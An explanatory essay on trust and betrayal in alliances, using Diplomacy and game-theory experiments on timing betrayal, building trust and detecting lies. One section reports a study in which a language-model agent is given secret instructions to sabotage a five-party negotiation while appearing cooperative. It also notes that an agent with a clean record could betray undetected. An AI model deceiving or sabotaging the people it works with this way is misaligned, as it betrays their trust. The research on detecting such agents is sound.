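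This also limits how often the tactic can work. If hostile players always waited, sensible victims would be just as wary at the crucial moment as on the first day, and a hostile player would do better to take small gains early. In theory, then, some hostile players should betray early and others should wait. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in such models, players typically build trust first and exploit it later, which destroys trust from then on.

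Sobel's model is the closest formal account of a well-timed betrayal, but it does not fit Diplomacy exactly because it assumes the betrayer was hostile from the start. A Diplomacy player may sincerely want an alliance for six game years, then change their mind when they see a way to reach the 18 centres needed to win. Their ally could not have predicted the betrayal by studying their earlier conduct, because they did not yet intend it.

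A player must decide how good an opportunity has to be before taking it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this decision for resources such as double agents and broken codes, which a government can seldom use without risking their exposure. He proposed setting a threshold and using the resource the first time the stakes reach it, and he illustrated the rule with a die whose roll sets the stakes.

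| Use the surprise on a roll of | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | $7.00 |
| 2 or more | $7.80 |
| 3 or more | $8.25 |
| 4 or more | $8.00 |
| 5 or more | $6.00 |
| 6 only | −$3.00 |

These are the averages for a game in which a player wins twice the number rolled by using the surprise and loses the number rolled for each turn of waiting. A player who holds out for a 6 waits five turns on average and loses more in that time than the 6 brings in. An ally in Diplomacy usually loses less by waiting, since the alliance brings in points in the meantime. That favours a higher threshold, unless another player is likely to take the exposed centres first or the ally is planning an attack too.

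Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A player who has predicted an ally correctly ten times when little was at stake still has weak evidence of what that ally will do when the stakes are high.

He also suggested that the parties to a treaty can sometimes remedy this by dividing it into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that no single stage makes betrayal worthwhile. Troop withdrawals often work this way. In Diplomacy, two allies can clear a shared border one unit at a time instead of both promising to empty it in the same season. This is harder with the final supply centres, because the eighteenth is worth far more than any other.

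*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a repeated relationship in which one player sends cheap-talk messages to another and one of the two controls how much is at stake. If the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes rise over time. Starting small limits what a victim can lose early on, but the best opportunity for betrayal then comes late.

### Striking first

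So far, each ally has assumed that the other will stay loyal. An ally who expects an attack faces a different choice. This example uses the same points as before, with p at 0.75, slightly above the threshold of 5/7, and assumes that if neither side attacks this season, the alliance holds for as long as it matters. These are England's expected points.

| | France keeps the agreement | France attacks |
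|---|---|---|
| England keeps the agreement | 12 | 0 |
| England attacks | 11 | 4 |

England prefers to keep the agreement if France keeps it, and to attack if France attacks. Loyalty is better on average only if England puts the chance of a French attack at 20% or less. At 25%, England should attack first, even though it would prefer the alliance to war. France faces the same choice, so two players who both want to cooperate can end up fighting purely out of suspicion.

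The stronger the common enemy, the more suspicion an alliance can withstand. With p at 0.9, England should stay loyal unless the chance of a French attack is above 76%. When the enemy has been weakened but not yet beaten, a small loss of trust can break the alliance, even though neither ally gains by betraying a loyal partner.

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how two sides' fears of attack might feed on each other. Each side fears an attack, and also fears that the other side's fear will provoke one. For example, England might think there is a 15% chance that France is planning to attack for gain, which is not enough to justify striking first. But England also knows that France has been worrying about England, and thinks there is a further 10% chance that France will attack for that reason. The combined 25% chance is enough for England to attack first.

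Precautions can make things worse by leading an ally to fear an attack. An English army that returns home to guard against France is also in position to invade it, and the French player cannot tell from the board which the English player intends. The English player can say the move is defensive, but a player about to attack would say the same.

If players can predict when an alliance will break, pre-emption makes it break earlier. A player who expects a partner to attack in season 8 should attack in season 7, and a partner who foresees this should attack in season 6. Experiments can measure how far people follow this reasoning.

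### When cooperation breaks down in experiments

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017; journal version 2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with students at New York University. In the new experiment, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for either 4 or 8 rounds, and they knew the number in advance. The computer then randomly paired everyone again for another game of the same length. Each student played 20 or 30 of these games.

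Each player got 51 points if both cooperated in a round and 39 if both defected. In the easy version, a player who defected alone got 63 points and the other got 22. In the difficult version these figures were 87 and 5, so a player could gain more by defecting and lose more by trusting a partner who defected.

Embrey and colleagues measured how risky it was to cooperate in each version by supposing that the partner would either cooperate until someone defected or always defect. Their measure is how likely a player must think the first kind of partner is for cooperating to be worthwhile. The same comparison gave 4 / (2n − 3) for England and France, and the second column below applies it to the experiment's payoffs.

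| Version | Trust needed | Cooperated in the first round, games 1–15 | Cooperated in the first round, games 16–30 | Cooperated in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows are the most informative because they compare games of four and eight rounds that require the same level of trust. Reasoning back from the eighth round takes more steps than from the fourth, so if people cooperated because they could not think that far ahead, the longer game should have produced more cooperation. But the difference in first-round cooperation was not statistically significant. Embrey and colleagues conclude that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from it,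 which is also why an alliance is worth keeping under the threshold of 5/7.

Once players had some experience, almost none cooperated in the last round. In the easy version with 8 rounds, cooperation began to fall sharply after six rounds in the early games and after four or five rounds in the later ones. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved earlier, as pre-emption predicts, but only by one round for every ten games played.

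Earlier experiments seemed to disagree about whether experience makes people defect sooner. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, for example, the first defection came in round 1.5 on average in the first game and in round 5.5 in the last. Embrey and colleagues explain this by separating two things players learn: to follow a plan, and to set the planned break earlier. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a round they have chosen, or until their partner defects, and to defect from then on. This makes early defections rarer, so the first defection comes later on average even as players move their planned break to an earlier round. In the easy version with 8 rounds, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last.

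Embrey and colleagues also estimated which plan would have earned the most against the other students. In the first game of the easy 8-round version, the best plan was to first defect in round 7 or 8. By the last game, it was to first defect in round 5 or 6. Choosing a slightly different round reduced earnings only slightly, which helps to explain why cooperation unravelled so slowly. In the difficult 8-round version, the best plan throughout was to defect from the start.

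The researchers used what they had learned about each student to simulate up to 1,000 games and see the effect of far more practice. In the easy 8-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80%, though it was still slowly falling. In the other versions, it soon fell below 10%. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) had reported a similar pattern in simulations of evolving populations, where cooperation could flourish for long periods before it eventually died out.

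The results only partly support the 1982 reputation model. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled somewhat faster, as the model suggests, but the effect seemed limited. The students also changed their beliefs about other people considerably from one game to the next, whereas the model describes a single game. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, writing after many more such experiments, still consider it unclear exactly what determines cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

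These figures may not apply directly to alliances. A defection is a betrayal only if the other player still expects cooperation, and an experienced student had little reason to expect it in the last round of one of these games. The surprises came earlier, when one student defected a round or two before the other had planned to. The games also had a fixed end and constant payoffs. Experienced players may likewise defect earlier in Diplomacy games with an agreed time limit, but this is less likely when players don't know when the game will end.

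### When a third player can join either side

In a two-player experiment, the worst a victim can do is stop cooperating, but in Diplomacy both the victim and the betrayer can also ask other players for help. Such help changes how much a season of war is worth after the betrayal, and therefore the threshold for keeping the alliance. In the table, a season of alliance is still worth 3 points and the betrayal 8.

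| After the betrayal, a third player | A season of war is worth, to the betrayer | Chance needed that the alliance still matters next season |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the victim | −2 | 0.50 |
| Stays out | 1 | 0.71 |
| Helps the betrayer | 2 | 0.83 |
| Fully replaces the lost ally | 3 | 1.00 |

When the enemy is nearly beaten and p is 0.5, an alliance would break if the third player stayed out, but could just survive if that player was sure to help the victim. An alliance against a strong enemy is worth breaking if the betrayer has an equally valuable new ally waiting. A player considering betrayal therefore has good reason to negotiate with the other powers first. Two-player games cannot show whether third parties side with victims, or how much the betrayer loses through retaliation and a damaged reputation when they do.

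The third player may be the common enemy, who tries to win over one of the allies. If England accepts an offer from Turkey, their war ends and England no longer needs French help, even though Turkey may still be strong. Two-player models have no equivalent, because in them the players can't influence the chance that the alliance still matters.

The allies can influence that chance too. If the weaker ally holds back to keep Turkey in the game, the stronger one may take the delay as bad faith.

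A third player can also break an alliance without offering anything. In the example with p at 0.75, England stays loyal if it thinks the chance of a French attack is 15%, but strikes first if it thinks the chance is 25%. Turkey can break the alliance by telling England that France is planning an attack, if that raises England's estimate from 15% to 25%. This can work even if the story is false and England knows that Turkey gains if England believes it. If France learns that England has heard the story, France also has a reason to attack.

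## How trust is built and measured

England might stay loyal if it puts the chance of a French attack at 15%, but strike first if it puts the chance at 25%. These estimates correspond to 85% and 75% trust. England has to base its estimate on what France does and says.

### Small first steps

People can test whether a stranger keeps promises by risking a little first. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is a "good" type, who gains from lasting cooperation, or a "bad" type, who prefers to betray. The partners jointly set how much is at stake, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the equilibria that serve the partners best, the stakes generally start small and grow, and the two types soon reveal themselves by acting differently.

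Bad partners reveal themselves early only if the stakes do not rise too fast. A cheat might be able to take 1 point now or wait for a next step that has a two in three chance of happening. If that step is worth less than 1.5 points, the cheat does better to take the point now, and the victim finds out after only a small loss. If it is worth 3 points, the cheat does better to wait, so the victim learns nothing from the first step.

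Small steps can build trust even between players who each think the other is probably unreliable. If a first step risks 1 point and a reliable partner will eventually be worth 100, the step is worth taking as long as the chance that the partner is reliable is above about 1%. Watson likewise finds that reliable players can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start.

Players who can talk may be tempted to move straight to full cooperation once both have passed a small test, since they would gain by doing so. But a bad partner who foresees this will behave well in the test. Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) looks for plans that the partners would not want to renegotiate, and under those plans bad partners take longer to reveal themselves.

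*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models buyers who place a trial order or fund a pilot project before trusting a firm in a developing country with a large one, because they don't know whether the firm can do the job. A Diplomacy player may doubt an ally's competence as well as their honesty, since an ally who writes down the wrong order can do as much damage as one who never meant to help.

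Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested how much of the stakes to hold back for the second round of a two-round prisoner's dilemma. In 2002 they had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play the game 20 times, each time with a new partner. In each round, a player could either take the round's value in points or give the partner three times that amount. In a round worth 4, for instance, each player could take 4 or give 12. The two rounds were always worth 10 together, but the computer varied the split. A pair could earn between 20 and 60 points per game.

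| Share of the stakes in round two | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in round two | Pair's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Players had little reason to show goodwill in the first round if little was at stake in the second. When nearly all the stakes were in the second round, they cooperated readily in the first but earned almost nothing from doing so.

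Early cooperation was a poor predictor of later cooperation. In the 894 games with something at stake in both rounds, both players cooperated in round one 232 times, and both cooperated again in only 26 of those games. In another 79 of the 232, one player kept giving while the other took, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a betrayal. Starting small raised earnings mainly by increasing cooperation in round one, and it rarely led to a lasting partnership.

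In a later experiment, *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) let players choose the split. The players came to favour starting small, and they gained more from it than players did when the experimenters imposed the same split. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports an online experiment in which only one side had to trust the other. The trusting side also earned more when the stakes started small and grew than when they stayed equal.

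Diplomacy players can build trust in small steps. England and France might first agree to keep their fleets out of the English Channel, then exchange support in Belgium, and only later leave their coasts unguarded. But capturing the last few supply centres is hard to divide into small steps, and a hostile ally of the kind in Sobel's model will keep the early agreements in order to gain trust.

### Costly help and mutual exposure

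Help is good evidence of friendliness if a hostile player would probably not have given it. A unit that gives support can do nothing else that season, which makes support a natural test. Suppose England thinks France is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that a friendly France would send support 90% of the time and a hostile France 30% of the time. If the support arrives, England should raise its estimate that France is friendly from 50% to 75%.

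The attack might also suit a hostile France, perhaps because it would remove a German army from the French border. If a hostile France would then support it 80% of the time, the same help raises England's estimate only to 53%. England learns most from help that brings France no benefit that season. In So Long Sucker, a player can give such help by donating a prisoner to someone who would otherwise be eliminated.

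Allies can also make themselves vulnerable to each other. If France leaves Brest empty beside an English fleet while England leaves London empty beside a French one, each has something to lose from a fight. In the earlier example, staying loyal was worthwhile if the alliance had at least a 0.71 chance of still mattering next season. If the victim's counterattack reduces the value of a season of war from 1 point to −1, that threshold falls to 0.56.

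This protection fails if the attacker can also defend its own exposed centres in the same turn. All orders take effect at once, so France could capture London and bring an army back into Brest in a single season. England would then have lost both London and its means of retaliation. Mutual exposure is safer when the units that could return to defend are several moves away, which also means that both allies have committed them elsewhere.

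### What cheap talk can reveal

Messages can build trust even though players give up nothing to send them. Whether a listener should believe a message depends on whether the sender would want it believed if it were false.

Suppose that in Diplomacy, France and England both want to defeat Germany, and France tells England it will attack Munich rather than Ruhr. England can rely on this, because English support for the wrong move would fail and France therefore gains from being believed only if it is telling the truth. But if France promises not to attack London, England learns nothing, because a hostile France would make the same promise as a friendly one.

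Allies' interests only partly overlap, so most of their conversations include both messages that are credible and messages that are doubtful. England can believe much of what France says about the war with Germany while doubting what it says about the English coast. As Germany weakens, the allies' interests overlap less, and England should also become more doubtful of what France says about the war.

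Some admissions are believable because the listener won't want to hear them. A player controlling France who warns England that they have no support to offer this season risks losing England's goodwill. A player planning to exploit England would usually do better to promise the support and then withhold it.

Players can also test each other's honesty by asking for specific promises and comparing them with the orders a few minutes later. In Diplomacy, for example, if a French army stays in Burgundy, England learns little about France's honesty unless France had promised to move it.

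### Demanding better odds from a person

The calculations so far treat betrayal like any other risk. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, found that people do not.

In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, a player could take a sure $10 or trust a stranger. Both players got $15 if the stranger honoured that trust, but a stranger who betrayed it got $22 and left the first player with $8. The researchers asked the first players what share of strangers would have to be trustworthy before they would take the risk. Someone who cared only about average earnings would have answered 29%.

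A second group faced the same payoffs, including those for another person, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome. A third group faced the draw with no other person involved. The average demand was 54% in the trust game, 32% in the draw that affected another person and 37% in the draw that did not. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 strangers (29%) honoured the trust.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike being betrayed as well as losing the money, a tendency now known as betrayal aversion. A player who trusts only if the chance of a trustworthy partner is at least 54%, and who otherwise cares only about average earnings, acts as if the $8 left after a betrayal were worth about $4.

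*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) extended the work to a total of 833 people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, including the original American participants. Across the whole sample, people demanded better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries individually, though each country's sample was fairly small. The participants were strangers who met once and could not talk, so the effect may well be larger or smaller among allies who have negotiated for hours.

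A similar aversion in Diplomacy would make alliances harder to form and easier to break. In the earlier example of striking first, England should stay loyal if the chance of a French attack is at most 20%. If being betrayed feels as bad as losing another 4 points, that limit falls to 11%.

### Trust as a running score

A player can also estimate trust by counting. In the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, the estimate is

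trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2),

where "kept" and "broken" are the numbers of promises that the other player has kept and broken. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting with one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one, so trust in a stranger is 0.5. Mathematically, the formula gives the average of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible level of reliability is, given the record. It assumes that all levels were equally likely at the outset.

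Recent conduct may be a better guide than older conduct. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9 after each round before adding the new evidence. The table compares the two versions for a player who makes one promise a round.

| Record | All promises count equally | Older promises count for less |
|---|---|---|
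| No promises yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 kept | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 kept | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 6 kept | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| 6 kept, then 1 broken | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 6 kept, then 2 broken | 0.70 | 0.62 |

In the example above, England needed trust of at least 0.80 to stay loyal. If all promises count equally, three kept promises are enough. If England is as averse to betrayal as the 11% limit implies, it needs trust of about 0.89, which takes seven kept promises.

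The score falls only a little after a breach. Six kept promises give 0.875, and one broken promise then lowers it to 0.78. Seven more kept promises bring it back to 0.875. Discounting makes the fall slightly larger, from 0.85 to 0.72, but the betrayer still scores higher than a stranger.

Both versions leave out how much each promise was worth. Suppose France keeps six promises, each of which it could have broken to gain one centre, then breaks a seventh and gains four. The formula gives this betrayal no more weight than a small lie. Weighting each promise by the number of centres involved would lower trust to 0.58 after the betrayal, but England would already have lost the four centres.

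A more cautious player would count only promises that were at least as tempting to break as the present one. France has never before had four centres to gain by breaking a promise, so it has no relevant record and England's trust should be 0.5 rather than 0.875. This may be too harsh on an honest ally that has never been tested at such stakes. But an average that ignores stakes gives little protection against a player who waits to betray, because that player's score is highest just before the attack.

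### When agents know whom to distrust

Sarker and colleagues tested whether trust scores help language-model agents, which are large language models that read the state of a negotiation, write messages and choose moves. In their experiment, TASMAN, five parties negotiate over a project, such as permits for freight hubs in Chicago, and must settle five issues with four options each. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, which passes if four of the five accept it, including the proposer. If 15 proposals fail, there is no deal.

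The same five parties negotiate 20 times in a row. Each agent carries over only a private score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties. One party is a saboteur with believable public priorities and secret instructions to prevent any agreement. Every negotiation has at least seven possible deals that all four honest parties could accept. A deal can pass without the saboteur's vote, but it needs the votes of all four honest parties.

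After each negotiation, the agents score one another in one of three ways:

- **Beta reputation.** The agent counts positive events, such as a commitment fulfilled, and negative ones, such as an unexplained new objection after the other parties have met the old one. Software then computes the score, giving each negotiation the same total weight however many events the agent reports.
- **A fixed rubric.** The agent works out five measures of obstruction, including how often a party's vote sank a deal that needed only one more acceptance and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
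- **Free judgement.** The agent chooses its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues ran six setups using four lightweight models. Their main results come from Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The other reasoning models already reached agreement more than 94% of the time without trust scores, and the models without reasoning often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

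The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, honest agents scored it below every honest party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. Over all 20 negotiations, free judgement worked best for Gemini and the rubric worked worst, while for Grok the rubric worked best and free judgement worst. The beta system was second best for both models and was the only method that stayed above 89% in every condition.

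Under the beta system, the saboteur's average score ended close to the starting value of 0.5, while honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A saboteur that simply keeps objecting gives the agents few clear breaches to count. When Grok agents used free judgement and had instructions on using the scores, those playing hard bargainers gave the saboteur 0.56 on average, compared with 0.31 from those playing pragmatic dealmakers. The hard bargainers often took its steady refusal as a sign of reliability.

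Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself produce more deals. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement. The honest parties were either two hard bargainers and two pragmatists, or one hard bargainer and three pragmatists.

| Trust scores and instructions | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
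| Beta scores only | 45.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Rubric scores only | 41.0 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 43.0 |
| Free-judgement scores only | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Beta scores with instructions | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
| Rubric scores with instructions | 52.0 | 58.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Free-judgement scores with instructions | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
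| Random scores, with instructions | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

Trust scores alone never raised agreement significantly. Agreement improved when Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the scores, for example by settling with trusted parties and not seeking a vote they would never get. Among Grok agents, it then rose by as much as 23 points over the version without trust scores. Gemini agents, under their best method, identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok agents did, but their largest gain in agreement was 16 points. With two hard bargainers, no version made a significant difference for Gemini agents.

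The last two rows of the table are controls that test whether the instructions help without useful scores. With every score fixed at 0.5, agreement was lower than with no trust scores in three of the four columns. Random scores made no significant difference in any column. Genuine scores did better than random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 19 points.

In one setting, random scores raised Grok's rate from 45.5% to 55.5%, though this could have been chance. Genuine scores raised it to 68.5%, so perhaps only about 13 points of the 23-point gain clearly depend on knowing whom to trust.

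Sarker and colleagues also tested whether instructions helped Grok agents form better scores or use them better. They took the scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents who had instructions. With one hard bargainer, agreement under the beta system rose from 35.5% to 66%, nearly as high as when the instructed agents formed their own scores. So the uninstructed agents had useful information but did not act on it.

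Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust–agreement gap. It is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores, under the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody knows the best possible instructions, but if any instructions raise the rate, the gap is at least as large as the increase. In the beta example, the gap is at least 30.5 points, so better use of the same scores would have avoided almost half of the failures.

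The agents' private reasoning suggests how they failed to use their trust scores. With two hard bargainers, around 90% of the failed Gemini negotiations that used trust scores, and up to 48% of the failed Grok ones, included a deal that every honest party could have accepted. These deals failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both voted against them. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to refuse. Gemini agents in this position ignored or overrode their trust scores 74% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok agents.

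The instructions nearly described what a saboteur would do. They warned that a party with a low score might promote an attractive deal only to keep others holding out. The experiment therefore shows that some agents can follow good advice about trust, but not whether they would find a good strategy without being told what kind of deceiver to expect.

The saboteur also obstructs from the first negotiation, whereas the ally who matters most in Diplomacy cooperates first and betrays later. Old evidence remains useful against a steady obstructor. When Sarker and colleagues recalculated the beta scores without discounting it, detection fell only from 91.0% to 89.8%. Old evidence would be misleading about an ally who changes sides. An agent with a perfect record over 15 negotiations would enter the sixteenth with a discounted beta score of 0.90, above the average for honest parties in the experiment,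 even if it had already decided to betray its partners.

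## Lies and warning signs before a betrayal

A record of kept promises is little help in detecting that an ally has just decided to attack. The ally's messages might help more, because a player planning an invasion has to keep writing as a friend. Niculae and colleagues looked for warning signs in about 145,000 messages between players from 249 Diplomacy games on two websites. A season in these games lasted nine days on average, so the players had plenty of time to write.

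In one of the games, the German player offered to support Austria's armies as they moved east and suggested which enemies each should fight. The two had been good allies for most of the game. The Austrian player called the plan perfect, thanked the German player warmly and then invaded Germany.

### How alliances ended in 249 games

Niculae and colleagues identified alliances from the players' orders. Two players counted as allies if they had supported each other at least twice in a row, over at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between one act of support and the next. The alliance ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed. The betrayer was the player who committed the first hostile act. If both players attacked in the same season, the researchers counted two betrayals.

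They assumed that the victims did not see the attack coming, because victims who expected it would have stopped helping. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every case. The definition ignores what the players said, so a player who openly ended an alliance and attacked the next season would also count as a betrayer.

Allies became enemies about five times as often as enemies became allies. Of alliances that had lasted two seasons, 35% ended in betrayal, compared with 23% of those that had lasted ten seasons or more. Among conflicts, 7% of those that had lasted two seasons ended in friendship, as did 5% of those that had lasted over ten. Long alliances may be safer partly because pairs with a strong reason to fight have already fallen out by then.

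Because an alliance's age matters this much, a program could seem to detect betrayal when it was only detecting young alliances. To prevent this, Niculae and colleagues matched each alliance that ended in betrayal with one that didn't but had lasted about as long and reached a similar stage of the game. The data they released contain 500 alliance histories, 250 that ended in betrayal and 250 that didn't.

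### How the messages changed

The researchers used software to measure how positive and polite each player's messages were, how often they used planning words such as "next" and "thereafter", how much they argued and how many requests they made. The measurements covered only messages sent before the last friendly act.

| | Over the alliance as a whole | As the betrayal approached |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | The betrayer was more positive than players in lasting alliances | The betrayer became more positive still |
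| Planning | The victim planned more than the betrayer | The victim planned more than before |
| Politeness | The betrayer was slightly more polite than the victim | The betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite |

In the lasting alliances, the two players were about equally positive and polite in their messages, and did about the same amount of planning. The difference in politeness over the whole alliance could have been due to chance, but its reversal near the end helped to predict when the attack would come.

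Niculae and colleagues suggest that the betrayers may have been overcompensating when they became more cheerful. Someone who expects the alliance to end next season also has less reason to write about the year after. But *Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!*, the researchers' own summary of the work, reports no apparent difference between betrayer and victim four or more seasons before the attack. Many betrayers may not have decided by then, in which case there was nothing to detect.

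The signs in the victim's messages are harder to interpret because the messages may help cause the betrayal. A player who keeps making plans and asking for favours may put pressure on the alliance, and rude requests may make an ally value the partnership less. Records of past games can't settle whether this happens. That would take an experiment in which some players are made to plan and ask more than others.

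### How weak the signal is

Niculae and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to use players' messages to tell seasons in doomed alliances from seasons in lasting ones. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing that the alliance would last. The improvement was statistically significant, but so small that a player would hardly notice it.

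A second classifier was designed to identify the season just before the last friendly act, using alliances that had lasted at least four seasons. Only 14% of the seasons were of this kind. The F1 score is high only if both precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that set off an alarm) are high. The classifier scored 0.31, while an alarm every season would have scored about 0.25. The false alarms included some near misses, with 39% coming within two seasons of the last friendly act.

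Niculae and colleagues point out that their classifier did better than the victims, who did no better than chance. The comparison is unfair to the players because the sample contains only alliances in which both players were still cooperating. A victim who noticed the danger, stopped helping and prepared a defence might never have entered it. All the victims in the sample had failed to act on any suspicions, so it can't show how often players in general see a betrayal coming.

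### How often players lie

Orders can show that an alliance ended, but not whether anybody lied first. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had senders in twelve games mark whether each message they wrote was a lie, and receivers mark whether they thought it was one.

The players labelled 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, about 5%. This is a low rate for a game known for treachery, but most messages between allies concern plans that both want to succeed. Players also have reason to lie rarely, since nobody would act on the word of a player who lied half the time.

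Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues later sorted these lies by keyword (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). About a third concerned moves on the board, such as a false promise of support. Far fewer were false declarations of friendship, excuses or claims of ignorance. More than half fit none of these categories.

Receivers caught about 20% of the lies, and only about 25% of their suspicions were correct. A neural network that Peskov and colleagues trained on the conversation and the players' relative strength did about as well. It caught 17% of the lies, and 26% of the messages it flagged were lies.

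Players missed four out of five lies, but a player who believed every message would have been right 95% of the time. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) links this tendency to believe to truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what they hear and usually lie only when the truth gets in the way of their goals. According to the same paper, police officers and other experts do not detect lies significantly better than anyone else, though structured interviews and scoring methods can raise accuracy to around 70%.

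The theory suggests that a Diplomacy player should pay less attention to how an ally writes and more to whether telling the truth would interfere with the ally's plans this season.

### Working out what a false promise would cost

Wongkamjan and colleagues turned this idea into a four-step method for judging proposals. It uses the value function from Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing AI that Bakhtin and colleagues built. This function estimates how well each player will do, given the board position and everyone's orders.

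1. Software translates a message into a proposal, made up of the orders that the sender wants from the receiver and those that the sender promises in return.
2. Cicero suggests what the receiver would do without the proposal, and the method considers how the sender could exploit a receiver who accepts it.
3. The value function estimates the results of these combinations of orders, giving three numbers.
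4. A classifier combines the three numbers with the wording of the message, as represented by a language model called BERT, and estimates the chance that the message is a lie.

Let R be the receiver's estimated future reward and S the sender's. In each pair of brackets, the receiver's choice comes first and the sender's second. The three numbers are:

- **Bait** = R(accept, keep promise) − R(own plan, keep promise). This is what the receiver gains by accepting an honest proposal.
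- **Switch** = R(accept, keep promise) − R(accept, betray). This is what the receiver loses if the sender breaks the promise.
- **Edge** = S(accept, betray) − S(own plan, betray). This is what a dishonest sender gains if the receiver accepts.

In one example, Austria and Italy are allies. Austria says that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support the army holding there. Austria actually intends to attack Trieste. Instead of giving that support, Italy could attack Vienna.

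| | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy supports Serbia rather than attacking Vienna, and Austria holds as promised | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy supports Serbia, and Austria holds rather than attacking Trieste | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria attacks Trieste, and Italy supports Serbia rather than attacking Vienna | 0.011 |

Italy would gain from accepting the offer if it is honest, but would lose nearly twice as much if Austria broke its promise. If Italy accepts and Austria attacks, Italy ends up 0.048 worse off than if it had attacked Vienna while Austria held.

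These numbers measure temptation and exposure, which can both be high even when a request for help is honest, because almost any serious joint attack requires someone to leave a border open. In preliminary tests, Wongkamjan and colleagues raised an alarm whenever all three numbers passed set limits, and only 14% of the alarms were correct.

The full method did much better on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, from the games that Peskov and colleagues collected. The table also includes two tests of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. In one, the researchers gave Llama the board, the messages and Cicero's predictions of the sender's orders, and asked it whether the sender was being deceptive. In the other, Llama compared the orders in the proposal with Cicero's predictions, and the researchers counted a message as deceptive if at least as many orders disagreed as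 agreed.

| Method | Lies caught (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| The players themselves | 20% | 25% |
| Llama, asked directly | 55% | 9.5% |
| Llama, comparing proposed and predicted orders | 6.5% | 15% |
| Limits on bait, switch and edge | 43% | 14% |
| Weighted sum of bait, switch and edge | 21% | 25% |
| Full method with BERT | 24% | 95% |
| Full method with RoBERTa, a stronger text model | 41% | 77% |

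When asked directly, Llama labeled 45.5% of the messages deceptive, including 412 true ones. It tended to treat any difference from Cicero's prediction as evidence of a lie, even though a Diplomacy player usually has several sensible moves. Also giving Llama the bait, switch and edge values led it to label slightly more messages deceptive but did not make it more accurate.

The 95% precision comes from only 20 alarms, 19 of them correct, so the true figure could easily be 80%. The training messages also came from the same twelve games as the test messages, so the classifier may have learned something about how particular players lie. Niculae and colleagues had avoided this problem by never using the same game for both training and testing.

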